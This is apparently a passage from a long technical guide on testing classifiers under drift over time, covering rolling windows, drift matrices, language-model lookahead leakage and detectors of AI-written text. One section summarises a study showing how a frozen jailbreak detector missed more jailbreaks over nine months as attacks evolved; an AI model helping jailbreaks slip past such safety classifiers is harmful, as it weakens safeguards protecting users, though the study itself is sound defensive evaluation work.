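| | Jan 2021 – Dec 2023 | Jul 2024 – Jun 2025 | |
| | Jan 2022 – Dec 2024 | Jul 2025 – Jun 2026 | |

*Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (2026) gives a formula for the number of rounds in a rolling window. With T periods of data, h periods for training and m for testing, moving forward one period at a time gives T − h − m + 1 rounds. A gap of g periods between training and testing reduces this to T − h − g − m + 1. The bank has 13 half-years of complaints with final labels. Each round uses six for training, one for the gap and two for testing, so 13 − 6 − 1 − 2 + 1 = 5 rounds are possible. The table shows the three that start in January.

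The right design depends on how people will use the classifier. *Application of machine learning to monster level prediction* (2026) predicts how powerful a new monster in a tabletop game should be. A single cutoff date would test the classifier on many years of later books, but game designers care about the next book or two. The study therefore used an expanding window, testing each round on the next books and then adding them to the training data. Each test set contained at least 100 monsters to limit the effect of chance. With 100 monsters and 84 percent accuracy, the margin of error for one round is still about 7 percentage points either way.

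According to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of sales forecasting, most practitioners prefer the expanding window, especially for short series, because it uses all the data. A rolling window is better if old cases have become misleading. Falessi and colleagues cite two studies of software in which classifiers did better without the oldest data. The rolling window also makes the rounds easier to compare, since each classifier trains on the same length of data. With an expanding window, a better score in the last round may be due to the larger training set.

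The bank could use these rounds to decide how much past data to train on, but only with labels that were final by the cut date. On 1 July 2025, complaints had final labels only up to December 2024, which covers the first round and half of the second. If the bank bases its choice on all three rounds, the last test year is no longer a fair test of that choice.

### The same people and machines on both sides

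The same customer can appear on both sides of a cut date. Someone who complained in 2023 may complain again in 2025, perhaps about the same problem and in the same words. A classifier that recognises the customer can repeat the earlier outcome without having learned anything about complaints in general. Malware families cause the same difficulty, as do game monsters, because designers often base new monsters on existing ones.

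Hendel measured this overlap in his audit of operational logs by splitting the data at the date by which 80 percent of the records had appeared. 95 percent of the hard drives and 75 percent of the mortgages had records on both sides of the split. A classifier could also tell whether two records came from the same drive or mortgage, with an AUC of 1.000 to three decimals in both datasets.

To measure how much recognition helps, he trained pairs of classifiers to separate drives that failed from drives that didn't, and mortgages with the event of interest from those without it. He gave both classifiers in a pair the same number of training records and tested them on the same records. One trained only on drives or loans that weren't in the test, while the other also trained on different records from the drives or loans that were. The table shows how much higher the second classifier's AUC was.

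| | Records split at random | Cut by date | Cut by date, with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard drives | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.019 |
| Mortgages | 0.061 | 0.043 | 0.032 |

Splitting the data by date hardly reduced the advantage for drives and reduced it by less than a third for mortgages. The advantage shrank more when a gap separated the training and test periods, with the classifiers trained on the first 70 percent of the timeline and tested only on the last 10 percent. The range of results for drives then included zero, but the advantage for mortgages remained.

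These figures come from a task in which recognising the drive is unusually helpful. Every record of a drive that failed counted as positive, however early, so recognising the drive was enough to predict its label. Hendel also tested a more realistic task, predicting whether a patient in intensive care would develop sepsis within 12 hours. When he split each patient's hours at random, training on the same patients raised the AUC by as much as 0.151. When he trained only on a patient's earlier hours, with outcomes that were already known, the advantage disappeared. Whether overlap inflates a score after a date cut therefore depends on how well old labels predict new ones.

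Having some of the same customers in the training and test sets can make the test more realistic, because many of the bank's complaints in 2027 will come from people who have complained before. If the bank wants to use the classifier for customers of another bank it has just bought, it should also hold out customers. It could set aside a random fifth of them, train on the other customers' complaints from before the cut, and test on the held-out customers' complaints from after it. The drawback is that the test set shrinks to about a fifth of its size.

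An easier option is to report separate scores for repeated and new cases. Gupta did this for the government purchases, where about half of the later California test lines had the same text as a training line. A neural network classified 53.1 percent of the repeated texts correctly and 27.1 percent of the new ones. Its overall score was 40.4 percent, more than 12 points from either group's score. In a second dataset, from Washington State, the scores were 90.6 percent for repeated texts and 82.9 percent for new ones.

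Gupta had built a product that looks up repeated purchases first and sends only the remaining ones to the classifier, so the relevant score was the one for new texts. Human reviewers accepted 32.4 percent of the classifier's suggestions. His earlier estimates for new California texts, from a random split, were 31.9 and 34.8 percent for two different methods. The close match may be partly luck, because the rates for the three customers spanned about nine points.

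### Students who overlap for four years

Predicting graduation is a harder case because the labels take years to arrive. In *Non-Overlapping Leave Future Out Validation (NOLFO)* (2024), Esbenshade, Vitale and Baker studied classifiers that estimate in ninth grade, the first year of American high school, whether a student will graduate. A developer who trains on the ninth-graders of 2015 has to wait until 2018 for their outcomes. Testing on the ninth-graders of 2016 would keep the test group later than the training group, but no school could have used the classifier in 2016.

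Their method requires the test students' inputs to date from after the training students' outcomes. A classifier trained on the class of 2015 is therefore tested on the ninth-graders of 2019. This is the same rule as for the bank, with a delay of four years instead of six months. A complete test needs eight years of records for ninth-graders and would need 24 years for first-graders.

The study used records of about 740,000 students in 76 school districts from 2005 to 2023. The classifiers below were trained on ninth-graders from 2006. The table compares their AUC on a random hold-out from that year with their AUC on ninth-graders from 2020.

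| Classifier | 2006 hold-out | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| XGBoost | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The scores in between varied but mostly stayed within 0.80 to 0.87. Classifiers trained on three years of students were somewhat steadier. Esbenshade and colleagues concluded that schools may be able to use a classifier for several years without retraining it. They also found that simpler tests, including ordinary cross-validation, gave estimates reasonably similar to those from the strict method.

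One of the separate classifiers trained for four large districts was an exception. Its AUC fell rapidly, even during the three training years. This kind of failure was not visible in the pooled data. Small districts are more likely to need the strict test but less likely to have enough data for it.

AUC may also not have reflected some changes, because it depends only on how students are ranked. If the pandemic had lowered every student's chance of graduating without changing their order, the AUC would have stayed the same, but a school using a fixed risk threshold would have missed many students who needed help. The researchers also note that they scaled many inputs separately for each year, which may have protected the rankings from gradual changes such as rising grades.

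### A fresh classifier for comparison

Suppose the bank's classifier scores 93 percent on a same-period hold-out and 84 percent on the test year, a time loss of 9 points. The bank can use a fresh reference classifier to find out whether newer training data would help.

The bank divides the complaints from July 2025 to June 2026 at random into two halves, trains a fresh classifier on one half and scores both classifiers on the other. If the old one scores 84 percent and the fresh one 86, then:

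time loss = [old, same period − fresh, later] + [fresh, later − old, later]

9 points = (93 − 86) + (86 − 84) = 7 + 2

Even a classifier trained on complaints from the test year is right about only 86 percent of that year's complaints, so 7 of the 9 points lost are due to harder data and the other 2 to the old classifier's age. Retraining more often would therefore gain the bank at most 2 points. If the fresh classifier had scored 92 percent, only 1 point would have been due to harder data and 8 to age, and frequent retraining would have been well worth the cost.

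*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets that change between training and testing, explains why both classifiers must be tested on the same cases. One of its tasks is to find heads of wheat in photographs, with training images from Europe and test images from North America. Farmers plant wheat more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to separate. A model could therefore score low on the American images because they are harder, and not because the region changed. On the same test images, a model trained only on the European images scored 49.6 percent, and one also trained on some of the American images scored 63.3 percent, so most or all of the 13.7-point difference comes from the training data.

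The two training sets should again be the same size, but the bank has five years of older complaints and only half a year's worth for the fresh classifier. The 86 percent may therefore be too low, and the estimated share of the loss due to age too small. *WILDS* keeps the total the same by replacing part of the old training data with later data, but the resulting score can still be too low because the model has to fit both periods at once. "Harder" also means harder for this kind of classifier with these inputs. A better classifier, or an extra input such as the customer's account type, might recover some of the 7 points.

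The bank also has to allow for chance. If the test half has 2,000 complaints and the two classifiers label 10 percent of them differently, the 2-point difference has a margin of error of about 1.4 points.

Retraining doesn't always help. *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (2025), a study of risk assessment, tested one old classifier on five successive batches of data and compared it with classifiers retrained on the data just before each batch. The average F1 score was 0.87 in both cases, although the old classifier's scores dropped slightly in the last two batches. Because the retrained classifiers used only data from before each test batch, their scores show what retraining would achieve in practice. A classifier trained on the test period itself is a stricter comparison. Holzinger and Colletti's drift matrix provides this comparison for every period, since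 its diagonal contains the scores of classifiers trained on data up to and including the test period.

### Language models that have read the future

The bank might use a language model to process the complaints. Such a model is trained on a huge collection of text, in a stage called *pretraining*, before it receives any of the bank's data. If that text runs to early 2026, it may include news of a late-2025 court ruling on overdraft fees. That news could help the model identify which complaints from the test year deserved compensation, even if the bank trains it only on complaints up to December 2024.

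*Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using these models in economic research, asked GPT-4o to predict from short descriptions whether 10,000 bills in the US Congress had passed. The bills dated from 1973 to 2016, well before the model's training ended. GPT-4o was right for 91.2 percent of House bills and 92.5 percent of Senate bills, but so few bills pass that predicting failure every time would have scored higher, at 92.6 and 94.0 percent. A second test showed leakage more clearly. Given only the first half of each description and asked to complete it, GPT-4o reproduced the missing half word for word for 344 bills.

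Telling the model to ignore later information made little difference. When told to use nothing from after each bill's introduction, it still completed 330 descriptions exactly. In a similar test on 10,000 financial headlines, exact completions rose from 60 to 73.

The paper recommends using a model with published, fixed weights and testing it only on documents from after the weights were published, because those documents cannot have been in its training data. For a test year that starts in July 2025, the bank would need a model whose weights were public by the end of June. According to the paper, this isn't possible with closed models, because their developers don't disclose the training data and may keep updating the model.

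A developer's stated cut-off date is less reliable than the publication date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates when a model's training data actually end by asking it about dated news events. It reports that many models have several boundaries, corresponding to different phases of training. A bank that relies on an early stated cut-off might not know that a later phase added newer text.

Another option is a model that was not trained on later text. *DatedGPT* (2026) introduces a series of models, each pretrained only on text up to a particular year, so the bank could use one whose training text ends in 2024. These models are small, though (the paper compares them with others of roughly one to two billion parameters), so a low score could be due to the model's size.

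*The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) used language models to turn company news into inputs for prediction. The inputs Llama-2 produced remained useful over long horizons, even when they came only from news more than three years old. Those from a model whose pretraining text ended in 1999, before the news sample began, lost most of their value after six months. This comparison alone can't show whether Llama-2 is better at extracting information from the news or learned from later text what happened to the companies.

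Comparing scores from before and after a model's training cut-off can help detect leakage. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) did this for forecasts of companies' capital spending. The forecasts were still informative after the cut-off, but the part that depended on memorised outcomes disappeared. Testing only on earlier years would therefore have overestimated how well the model forecasts.

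A steady score doesn't prove that a model is free of leakage, however. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used two kinds of question based on dated research papers. On fill-in-the-blank questions taken directly from the abstracts, models usually scored lower for papers from after the cut-off. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, dropped from 48.1 to 42.9 percent. On problems that another language model wrote from the papers' theorems, eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher for papers from after their cut-offs. The earlier papers may well have been in the training data in both cases, but the rewritten problems gave the models little chance to use what they had memorised.

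A drop in accuracy after the cut-off is also ambiguous, because the later cases may be harder or the model may be out of date. If the earlier test cases were in the pretraining data, A(same) is too high, and A(same) − A(later) includes the effect of memorisation as well as the loss over time. Private complaints are unlikely to have been in the pretraining data word for word, but news about the bank may have been.

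Using an older model also has a drawback, because the bank will probably want a newer one in 2027. If it chooses a model released in November 2026, the first complaints that model cannot have learned about will have final labels in May 2027, and a full test year will not be complete until spring 2028.

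## The case for testing over many later periods

A later-period hold-out gives one score for one classifier in one period. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, a paper on clinical prediction, argues that one good result of this kind proves little. On this view, a tester needs scores for many cut dates and many later periods, and should keep testing once the classifier is in use.

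The yearbook portraits show how misleading a single cut date can be. Holzinger and Colletti trained a new version of each network for every year with enough portraits, 104 years in all. These are the results for their largest convolutional network at three of the cut-offs:

| Trained on portraits up to | Accuracy on that year | Average accuracy on later years | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 97% | 80% | 17 points |
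| 1978 | 86% | 91% | −5 points |
| 2012 | 93% | 98% | −5 points |

Testing only one version of the network can mislead, because accuracy on later years fell for the 1944 version but rose for the 1978 version. The portraits from 1978 were probably hard to classify, since 18 of the study's 21 models did better on later years than on that one. The 2012 version could be tested on only one later year. Across all the cut-offs, the network lost an average of 14 points.

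### The drift matrix

Holzinger and Colletti arrange such results in a drift matrix, with one row for each training cut-off and one column for each test period. The entry M(i, j) is the score of a classifier trained on data up to period i and tested on period j. They hold out a random 30 percent of each period's examples from training and use only those to score a classifier on periods it trained on. For later periods, they use all the examples, since the classifier has seen none of them.

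Here is a small invented matrix of accuracies:

| Trained up to | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 90% | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| Year 2 | 90% | 92% | 84% | 83% |
| Year 3 | 89% | 91% | 88% | 86% |
| Year 4 | 89% | 91% | 88% | 94% |

The diagonal (90, 92, 88, 94) contains the same-period scores, and the six entries to the right of it are later-period scores. An ordinary later-period hold-out produces only one of those six, so its result could range from 79 to 86 percent depending on the years chosen. The first row shows one classifier's accuracy over time. In the last column, where the test year is fixed, classifiers trained on more recent data score higher. The entries just right of the diagonal (86, 84, 86) are the scores a developer would have achieved by retraining every year.

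Three numbers summarise the matrix:

same-period score = average of all M(i, i)

later score = average of all M(i, j) with j > i

decay = same-period score − later score

In the example, these are 91, 83 and 8. For scores where lower is better, such as average error, the subtraction is reversed so that a positive decay always means performance got worse.

The later-period average gives more weight to early cut-offs. For the portraits, a classifier trained up to the first of 104 years is tested on 103 later years, while one trained up to the 103rd is tested on only one. As a result, three quarters of the later-period entries come from cut-offs in the first half of the timeline, when the training sets were smaller. The same-period average weights every cut-off equally, so if classifiers improve with more data, the decay will be positive even when nothing about the portraits changes.

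The same problem affects the study's *forgetting curves*, which plot the average score against the number of periods between the cut-off and the test. In the invented matrix, the curve falls from 91 percent with no gap to 85.3, 81.5 and finally 79 percent. The last point is a single entry, from the classifier with the least training data. On the portraits, the curves for all the models end near 50 percent, the same as guessing. But the widest gaps involve only the earliest classifiers, and those trained on 1905 alone averaged 45 to 51 percent on later years, whatever the type of network. They probably had too few portraits to learn much, so the end of the curve is weak evidence of how a well-trained classifier's accuracy would change over a century.

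### Portraits and paper topics

On the portraits, accuracy fell about 14 points from 93 percent for the best convolutional networks and 7 points from 69 percent for the small, simple network. Holzinger and Colletti also tested nine networks that other developers had pretrained on large image collections, training only a final layer on the portraits. Accuracy fell 8 to 10 points for these pretrained networks, but their average accuracy on later years was only 58 to 71 percent, compared with 79 percent for the best convolutional network.

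Holzinger and Colletti explain the pattern by the features each network uses. A convolutional network picks out small details that separate male from female portraits very well within a period, but these details are the first to become unreliable when hairstyles, clothing and image quality change. Maps of which pixels influenced the predictions fit this explanation. When the training data ran to 1970 instead of 1950, the area that influenced the convolutional network's predictions narrowed to the region around the eyes, while the simpler network still used the whole picture.

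Accurate classifiers may also lose more points simply because they start further above guessing, which gets 50 percent here. The best convolutional network started 43 points above guessing and lost 14 of them, or 32 percent of its advantage. The small simple network started 19 points above and lost 7, or 37 percent. DINOv3, the pretrained network with the smallest loss in points, lost half its advantage. By this measure, the convolutional network held up best of the three.

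The second classification task was to assign papers on the preprint server arXiv to seven subject areas in physics and computer science, using titles and abstracts from 2000 to 2025. The score is AUC, averaged over the subjects. Most models scored about 96 to 98 percent in the same period and lost about 3 points, whatever their design. Two pretrained language models, DeBERTa-v3 and ELECTRA, started at about 92 to 93 percent and lost 6.5 and 7.3 points.

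These small losses may understate how much classifiers degrade over time. The models trained from scratch all took their input from RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019, so a classifier "trained up to 2008" relied on a language model trained on text from the following decade. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that the losses were small because RoBERTa had already learned the vocabulary of the later papers. A small loss in AUC could also accompany a larger drop in accuracy at a fixed threshold, as in the study of high-school graduation.

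### Whether same-period scores predict later ones

In Holzinger and Colletti's results, a classifier's same-period accuracy predicts its later accuracy very well. The top 14 of the 21 portrait models rank in the same order on both scores, and the rank correlation over all 21 is 0.99. The seven weakest models for paper topics also rank in the same order on both. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that same-period accuracy doesn't predict robustness over time, and that the model with the best held-out score is often the least robust in use. This is true if "robust" means losing few points, but a developer choosing a classifier will usually care more about its later accuracy.

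The size of the loss is much harder to predict. On portraits, the models with the highest scores lost the most points, while on paper topics, the two models with the lowest scores lost the most. Even on a single task, the same network scored 97 percent for 1944 and then lost 17 points, but scored 93 percent for 2012 and then gained 5.

Rankings can change too, particularly when the early lead is small. For its third task, predicting star ratings of Amazon products from review text, the study compared networks that processed words in order with simpler ones that ignored word order. When trained only on data from the first half of 2014, the networks that used word order had a slightly lower average error in the same period (0.86 against 0.88) but a higher error later (1.10 against 0.99). When trained on data up to mid-2017, they had a larger initial lead (0.66 against 0.73) and stayed ahead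 later (0.79 against 0.82). In a similar case, the network-traffic classifiers SEROA and ET-BERT differed by half a point on a random split and by 7 points on later data.

Holzinger and Colletti also did not match the types of network for size. On the portraits, the smallest versions of three types lost less accuracy than the larger ones, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between types is due to design. They ran each model only three or five times and did no formal significance tests, and they advise against reading much into small differences in rank.

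Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022), in *Building for Tomorrow*, provide separate evidence that the two scores move together. They trained text classifiers on one year at a time and tested them on every other year in three collections: tweets about gender equality from 2014 to 2019, general tweets labelled by sentiment from 2013 to 2020, and Amazon book reviews from 2000 to 2018. Within each collection, every year had the same number of examples and the same mix of labels, so a later cut-off didn't add training data, as it did in Holzinger and Colletti's averages. The combination of language model and learning algorithm that did best in its own year also tended to do best in other years. Alkhalifa and colleagues recommend choosing the combination by its same-year performance when labels exist for only one year.

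The losses depended mostly on the collection. On the gender-equality tweets, the F1 score of the best language model fell by more than 10 percent over five years. Scores on future book reviews stayed level or rose, including for classifiers trained 18 years earlier. The vocabulary of the reviews shrank over time, so later reviews contained fewer words that were absent from an old classifier's training data.

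This suggested a way to anticipate a loss without new labels. The *familiarity score* divides the number of words that the training and test texts share by the number that appear only in the test texts. If a month of new messages contains 9,000 familiar words and 3,000 unfamiliar ones, the score is 3. The score's correlation with the classifier's performance was between 0.49 and 0.58 in the three collections, so it accounts for only a quarter to a third of the variation in performance. It can serve as a warning but can't replace labelled tests.

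### A safety classifier over nine months

The portraits and book reviews changed for reasons unrelated to classifiers, but people try to get past a safety classifier. One kind of safety classifier detects "jailbreaks", messages meant to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent.

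This decline would hardly show up in overall accuracy. Jailbreaks make up about 17 percent of the collection. If that share and the rate of false alarms stayed constant, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points while misses became 27 times as common. The speed of the decline is approximate because Piet and colleagues reconstructed part of the timeline by sampling jailbreaks according to their popularity at the time. The result also covers only one detector with one cut-off, which is equivalent to a single row in a drift matrix.

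### Detectors of AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text are a useful test case because much of the change they face happens on known dates, when companies release new language models. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) built a kind of drift matrix with model versions in place of periods. They took 4,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT and had them rewritten by 23 versions of language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026. They set each detector's threshold to give false alarms on about 1 percent of human abstracts.

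Detectors trained and tested on the same model version caught a median of 99.9 percent of the rewrites. In a more realistic test, detectors were trained only on a company's earlier versions and tested on the next one. They caught more than 85 percent of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions with a predecessor, but only 26.6 percent for GPT-5 and 3.8 percent for Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

A detector trained on the Muse-Glimmer rewrites caught 97.4 percent of them, so they were not especially hard to detect, and almost the whole failure was due to outdated training data. There was no gradual decline to warn of it. The detectors had done well on Meta's two previous releases, and they caught more than 99 percent of the rewrites by the version just before Muse-Glimmer. Even a correctly designed later-period hold-out would have been badly misleading if it had ended one release earlier.

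Elapsed time was generally a poor predictor of how many rewrites a detector would catch. A detector trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6 percent of rewrites by GPT-5 or any later OpenAI version, but one trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86 percent of those by Qwen3.8. The difference in vocabulary between two versions was a better predictor. The larger the difference, the smaller the share of rewrites caught tended to be (rank correlation −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most in vocabulary from their closest predecessors.

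Retraining on the newest version alone isn't enough, because people still submit text from older ones. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest versions caught at most 0.2 percent of GPT-4's rewrites. Nakajima and Mizuno tried to cover all the versions by running 23 specialised detectors side by side, but the combination wrongly flagged 12 percent of human abstracts. A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 versions wrongly flagged only 0.8 percent of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

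Newer language models are not always harder to detect. Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram, a commercial detector, and found no significant relation between a model version's release date and the share of its rewrites that Pangram missed. Pangram missed 6.5 percent of the rewrites by GPT-5, the lowest share for any version tested, and 80 percent of those by Muse-Glimmer.

Other studies found that some detectors performed well on text from language models they hadn't been trained on. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) trained a detector on ChatGPT's answers and tested it on five other models, all fairly small. Its AUC was between 0.976 and 0.993 when the questions were of the same kind. Changing the source of the questions reduced performance more, and another detector in the study fell to an AUC between 0.50 and 0.61, close to guessing.

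Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025), in *LLMTrace*, removed whole families of language models from a detector's training data, and the detector's F1 on the missing family fell by less than 1.5 points. Other models of similar age remained in the training data, so this did not test the detector on future models. In a related task, finding the AI-written passages within a text, newer models appeared easier to detect, with F1 rising by 0.11 per year. Tolstykh and colleagues attribute this to model size, because the oldest models in their test were also small ones whose text the detector handled badly.

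In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors on texts from three language models released after the training data. One detector was trained on the PAN collection and the other on COLING. The table shows the share of AI-written texts each detector missed.

| Language model | PAN detector | COLING detector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.3% | 3.4% |
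| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.4% | 18.4% |

The PAN detector had missed 2 percent on its own test data, so it did better on two of the three newer models. Testing on only one of the newer models would have misrepresented both detectors. The COLING detector's low figures are also less impressive than they look, because a detector that flags nearly everything will miss little from any new model. This test contained no human writing, and in a separate analysis the same type of detector wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts (74 percent).

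### Frontier models as detectors

A general-purpose language model can also act as the detector without special training. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had each of 15 models from three generations write 1,000 texts, then asked every model to judge all of these and 1,000 human texts. As detectors, the models from 2023 and early 2024 averaged 52 percent accuracy, hardly better than guessing, and those from 2026 averaged 94 percent. The generation of the model that wrote the text mattered less, although the newest models' texts were somewhat harder to detect.

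The old models scored badly even on data from their own time, so their low scores are not a sign of ageing. GPT-3.5, for example, had an F1 score of only 0.03 on its own texts because it labelled almost everything as human. When an old classifier does badly on new data, a tester therefore also has to check the diagonal of the drift matrix, which shows how the classifier did on data from its own time.

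Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested 72 models and found that the best now match specialised detectors. On about 36,000 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97 percent of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Pangram 4.1, a newer version than the one in Nakajima and Mizuno's study, also detected 97 percent of the AI-written texts.

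Since those documents were public, the models may have seen some of them in training. Desai and colleagues therefore also tested the detectors on 200 stories that people published, or language models generated, after the detectors' training cut-offs. Accuracy was at most 3.4 percent lower than on the older fiction. The frontier models agreed with Pangram on 93 to 98 percent of 1,000 news articles published after the release of every model in the study. Nobody knew for certain who had written those articles, so this result does not measure accuracy.

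Frontier models used as classifiers still need repeated tests. A publisher who switches to each new release gets a different classifier, and the results for the previous one don't automatically carry over. Commercial detectors also change. On 30 September 2026, Pangram retired the version that Nakajima and Mizuno had tested, shortly after they finished.

### From past tests to a claim about the future

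Every test so far describes periods that are already over. To say anything about the next one, a tester must assume some limit on how much the data will change. The *total variation distance* gives a simple way to state such a limit. Take any set S of cases, where a case is an input together with its correct label, and compare how common the set is in two periods. The distance is the largest difference that any choice of S can produce:

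TV(P, Q) = largest value of |P(S) − Q(S)|

The distance is 0 if the two periods are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common. It is 0.01 if 1 percent of all mail is replaced by a new kind of message, or if the messages stay the same but the correct label changes for 1 percent of them. The measure therefore covers changes in inputs, class frequencies and labels.

Now let S be the set of cases that a fixed classifier labels correctly. The share of cases in S is then the classifier's accuracy, so accuracy can't change by more than the distance between the periods. If the distribution moves by at most d in each period, accuracy can fall by at most d each time, and after k periods:

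A(k) ≥ A(0) − k × d

If a classifier starts at 95 percent accuracy and d = 0.01, its accuracy after five periods is at least 95 − 5 × 1 = 90 percent. The starting figure has to be the classifier's true accuracy at the end of its training period. An estimate from a hold-out of 1,000 cases has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, which could reduce the lower bound to 88.6 percent.

The bound describes the worst case, in which the classifier got every departing case right and gets every new one wrong. If the departing cases are typical and the classifier gets half of the new ones right, its accuracy falls by about 0.45 points per period, or a little over 2 points in five periods. But the bound needs no assumption about which cases change, and it holds for any classifier, however complicated.

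Finding d is difficult. It can't be determined from past accuracy, because a change in accuracy only shows that the distribution moved by *at least* that much. If one malware family replaces another and a detector catches both, its accuracy stays the same even though the data have changed considerably, and it may not recognise the next family.

Measuring the distance d directly is no easier. Almost every long email is unique, so two samples from the same week share hardly any messages, and comparing them message by message would put d near 1 even if nothing had changed. A tester can instead group the messages, for example by topic or vocabulary, and compare the share of messages in each group. But grouping can only hide differences, so apart from sampling error this again gives a lower limit on d, while the bound requires an upper limit.

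Even perfect knowledge of all past distances would not limit the next one, because two histories can be identical up to today and differ afterward. Before Muse-Glimmer came out, for example, no one could have used the earlier abstracts to rule out a new version whose rewrites a detector would almost entirely miss.

The effect on a journal would also depend on how quickly people adopted the new version. Suppose 20 percent of submitted abstracts are AI-written, and a tenth of those are written with the new version in its first month. That is 2 percent of all submissions, so the detector's overall accuracy would fall by at most 2 points, even if it missed all of those abstracts. If all the users switched at once, accuracy could fall by as much as 20 points. The detector's past scores can't be used to predict how quickly people will switch.

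Testing over many periods does help if a tester is willing to assume that the future will resemble the past in a weaker sense. Suppose the tester has measured n losses, each from one period to the next, and treats the coming loss as another draw from the same process, with every ordering equally likely. Then the chance that the coming loss will be the largest so far is

1 / (n + 1)

The chance is 50 percent with one past loss, 10 percent with nine, and 5 percent with 19. This is perhaps the clearest reason to prefer many later periods to one. But a large drift matrix contains less evidence of this kind than its size suggests, because 20 periods provide 190 later-period entries but only 19 steps from one period to the next.

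The detectors had only two good results on Meta's models before Muse-Glimmer. By this rule, the third result had a one in three chance of being the worst, so the failure should not have been a great surprise. The rule does not hold if the losses follow a trend, since the next loss is always the largest when each period is worse than the last.

Continued testing depends less on such assumptions, because each new test replaces A(0) with a recent figure and resets k to zero. The tests can be small. Suppose someone labels 200 random cases every month and raises an alarm when the classifier gets less than 92 percent of them right. If its true accuracy is still 95 percent, the alarm will go off falsely in about one month out of 40. If its accuracy has dropped to 90 percent, the alarm will go off in about four months out of five.

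Late labels limit how current these tests can be. A bank that waits six months to learn the outcome of a complaint can only measure how accurate its classifier was six months ago. With monthly periods and d = 0.01, the bound allows accuracy to have fallen by up to 6 percentage points since then. For AI-text detectors, Nakajima and Mizuno recommend a new check whenever a company releases a language model, however recent the last check was. A journal can generate its own labelled examples as soon as the model is available, and the difference in vocabulary can help it decide which releases to examine first.

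## What a 90 percent out-of-sample cut-off establishes

Suppose a company decides to use a classifier only if its out-of-sample accuracy is at least 90 percent, and the classifier scores 91. Its true accuracy on cases like the ones tested, from the same periods, was probably near or above 90 percent. But the company can't tell from the score alone whether the classifier will do as well next year, or even whether it is useful.

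Whether a classifier meets the 90 percent cut-off can depend on which hold-out the company used. All four classifiers in the SEROA comparison would have passed on a random hold-out, where they scored above 90 percent, and failed on later traffic, where they scored below 84 percent. Even a pass on later data shows only how accurate the classifier was over a period that has ended. Under the total-variation bound, a true accuracy of 90 percent guarantees only 85 percent after five periods if the distribution moves by up to 0.01 in each.

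### Why people fix a mark in advance

A pass mark differs from the decision threshold, the score above which a classifier flags a case. In *Information and reference requirements for auditing collider classifiers*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) call the pass mark a "claim threshold" and insist that an analyst choose both numbers before seeing the results.

A fixed cut-off has the advantage of being simple, public and hard to argue away afterwards. A manager with no training in statistics can see that 87 percent falls short of 90. A developer who has agreed to the cut-off can't look at the 87 and then decide that 85 was good enough or that some other measure was fairer.

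Whether a classifier passes an audit can depend on how its accuracy is measured. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues simulated audits of classifiers that pick out Higgs boson events in particle collisions. They compared audits that counted every event equally with audits that weighted events by how often physicists expect them, adjusting the pass mark to match. In 19,680 comparisons, switching the measure turned 536 passes into undecided results and 226 undecided results into passes. That is only about 4 percent of the comparisons, but a developer who could choose the measure after seeing the results could choose the more favourable one.

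In *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers*, Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that searches satellite radar images for a type of ocean wave. Its precision was 0.93 in their final test, and they promised in advance to publish its precision in live use, whatever it turned out to be. As promised, they published the live figure, 0.79, and reported that their prediction had failed.

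### How many cases

A score of 90 percent on a small test is weak evidence that the true accuracy is 90 percent. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues treat a claim that accuracy meets a cut-off as supported if the whole confidence interval is at or above the cut-off, refuted if the whole interval is below it, and unresolved otherwise. The table applies this rule to a cut-off of 90 percent, with ordinary 95 percent intervals.

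| Correct labels | Interval for the true accuracy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 83 to 94% | Unresolved |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88 to 92% | Unresolved |
| 930 of 1,000 | 91 to 94% | Supported |
| 860 of 1,000 | 84 to 88% | Refuted |

A score of exactly 90 percent can't establish whether the true accuracy is above 90 percent, however large the test is, because the confidence interval always extends below the score. To be 95 percent confident that the true accuracy is above 90 percent, a tester needs 96 correct labels out of 100, 916 out of 1,000 or 9,050 out of 10,000.

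If a classifier only has to score 90 percent on the test, one whose true accuracy is 88 percent passes a test of 100 cases about a third of the time. A stricter rule, which requires the one-sided 95 percent lower confidence bound on accuracy to be above 90 percent, makes such passes rare. But if the test is small, it also fails many classifiers whose true accuracy is above 90 percent. Under this rule, a classifier with a true accuracy of 92 percent needs about 1,300 test cases to have an 80 percent chance of passing, and one with a true accuracy of 91 percent needs about 5,400.

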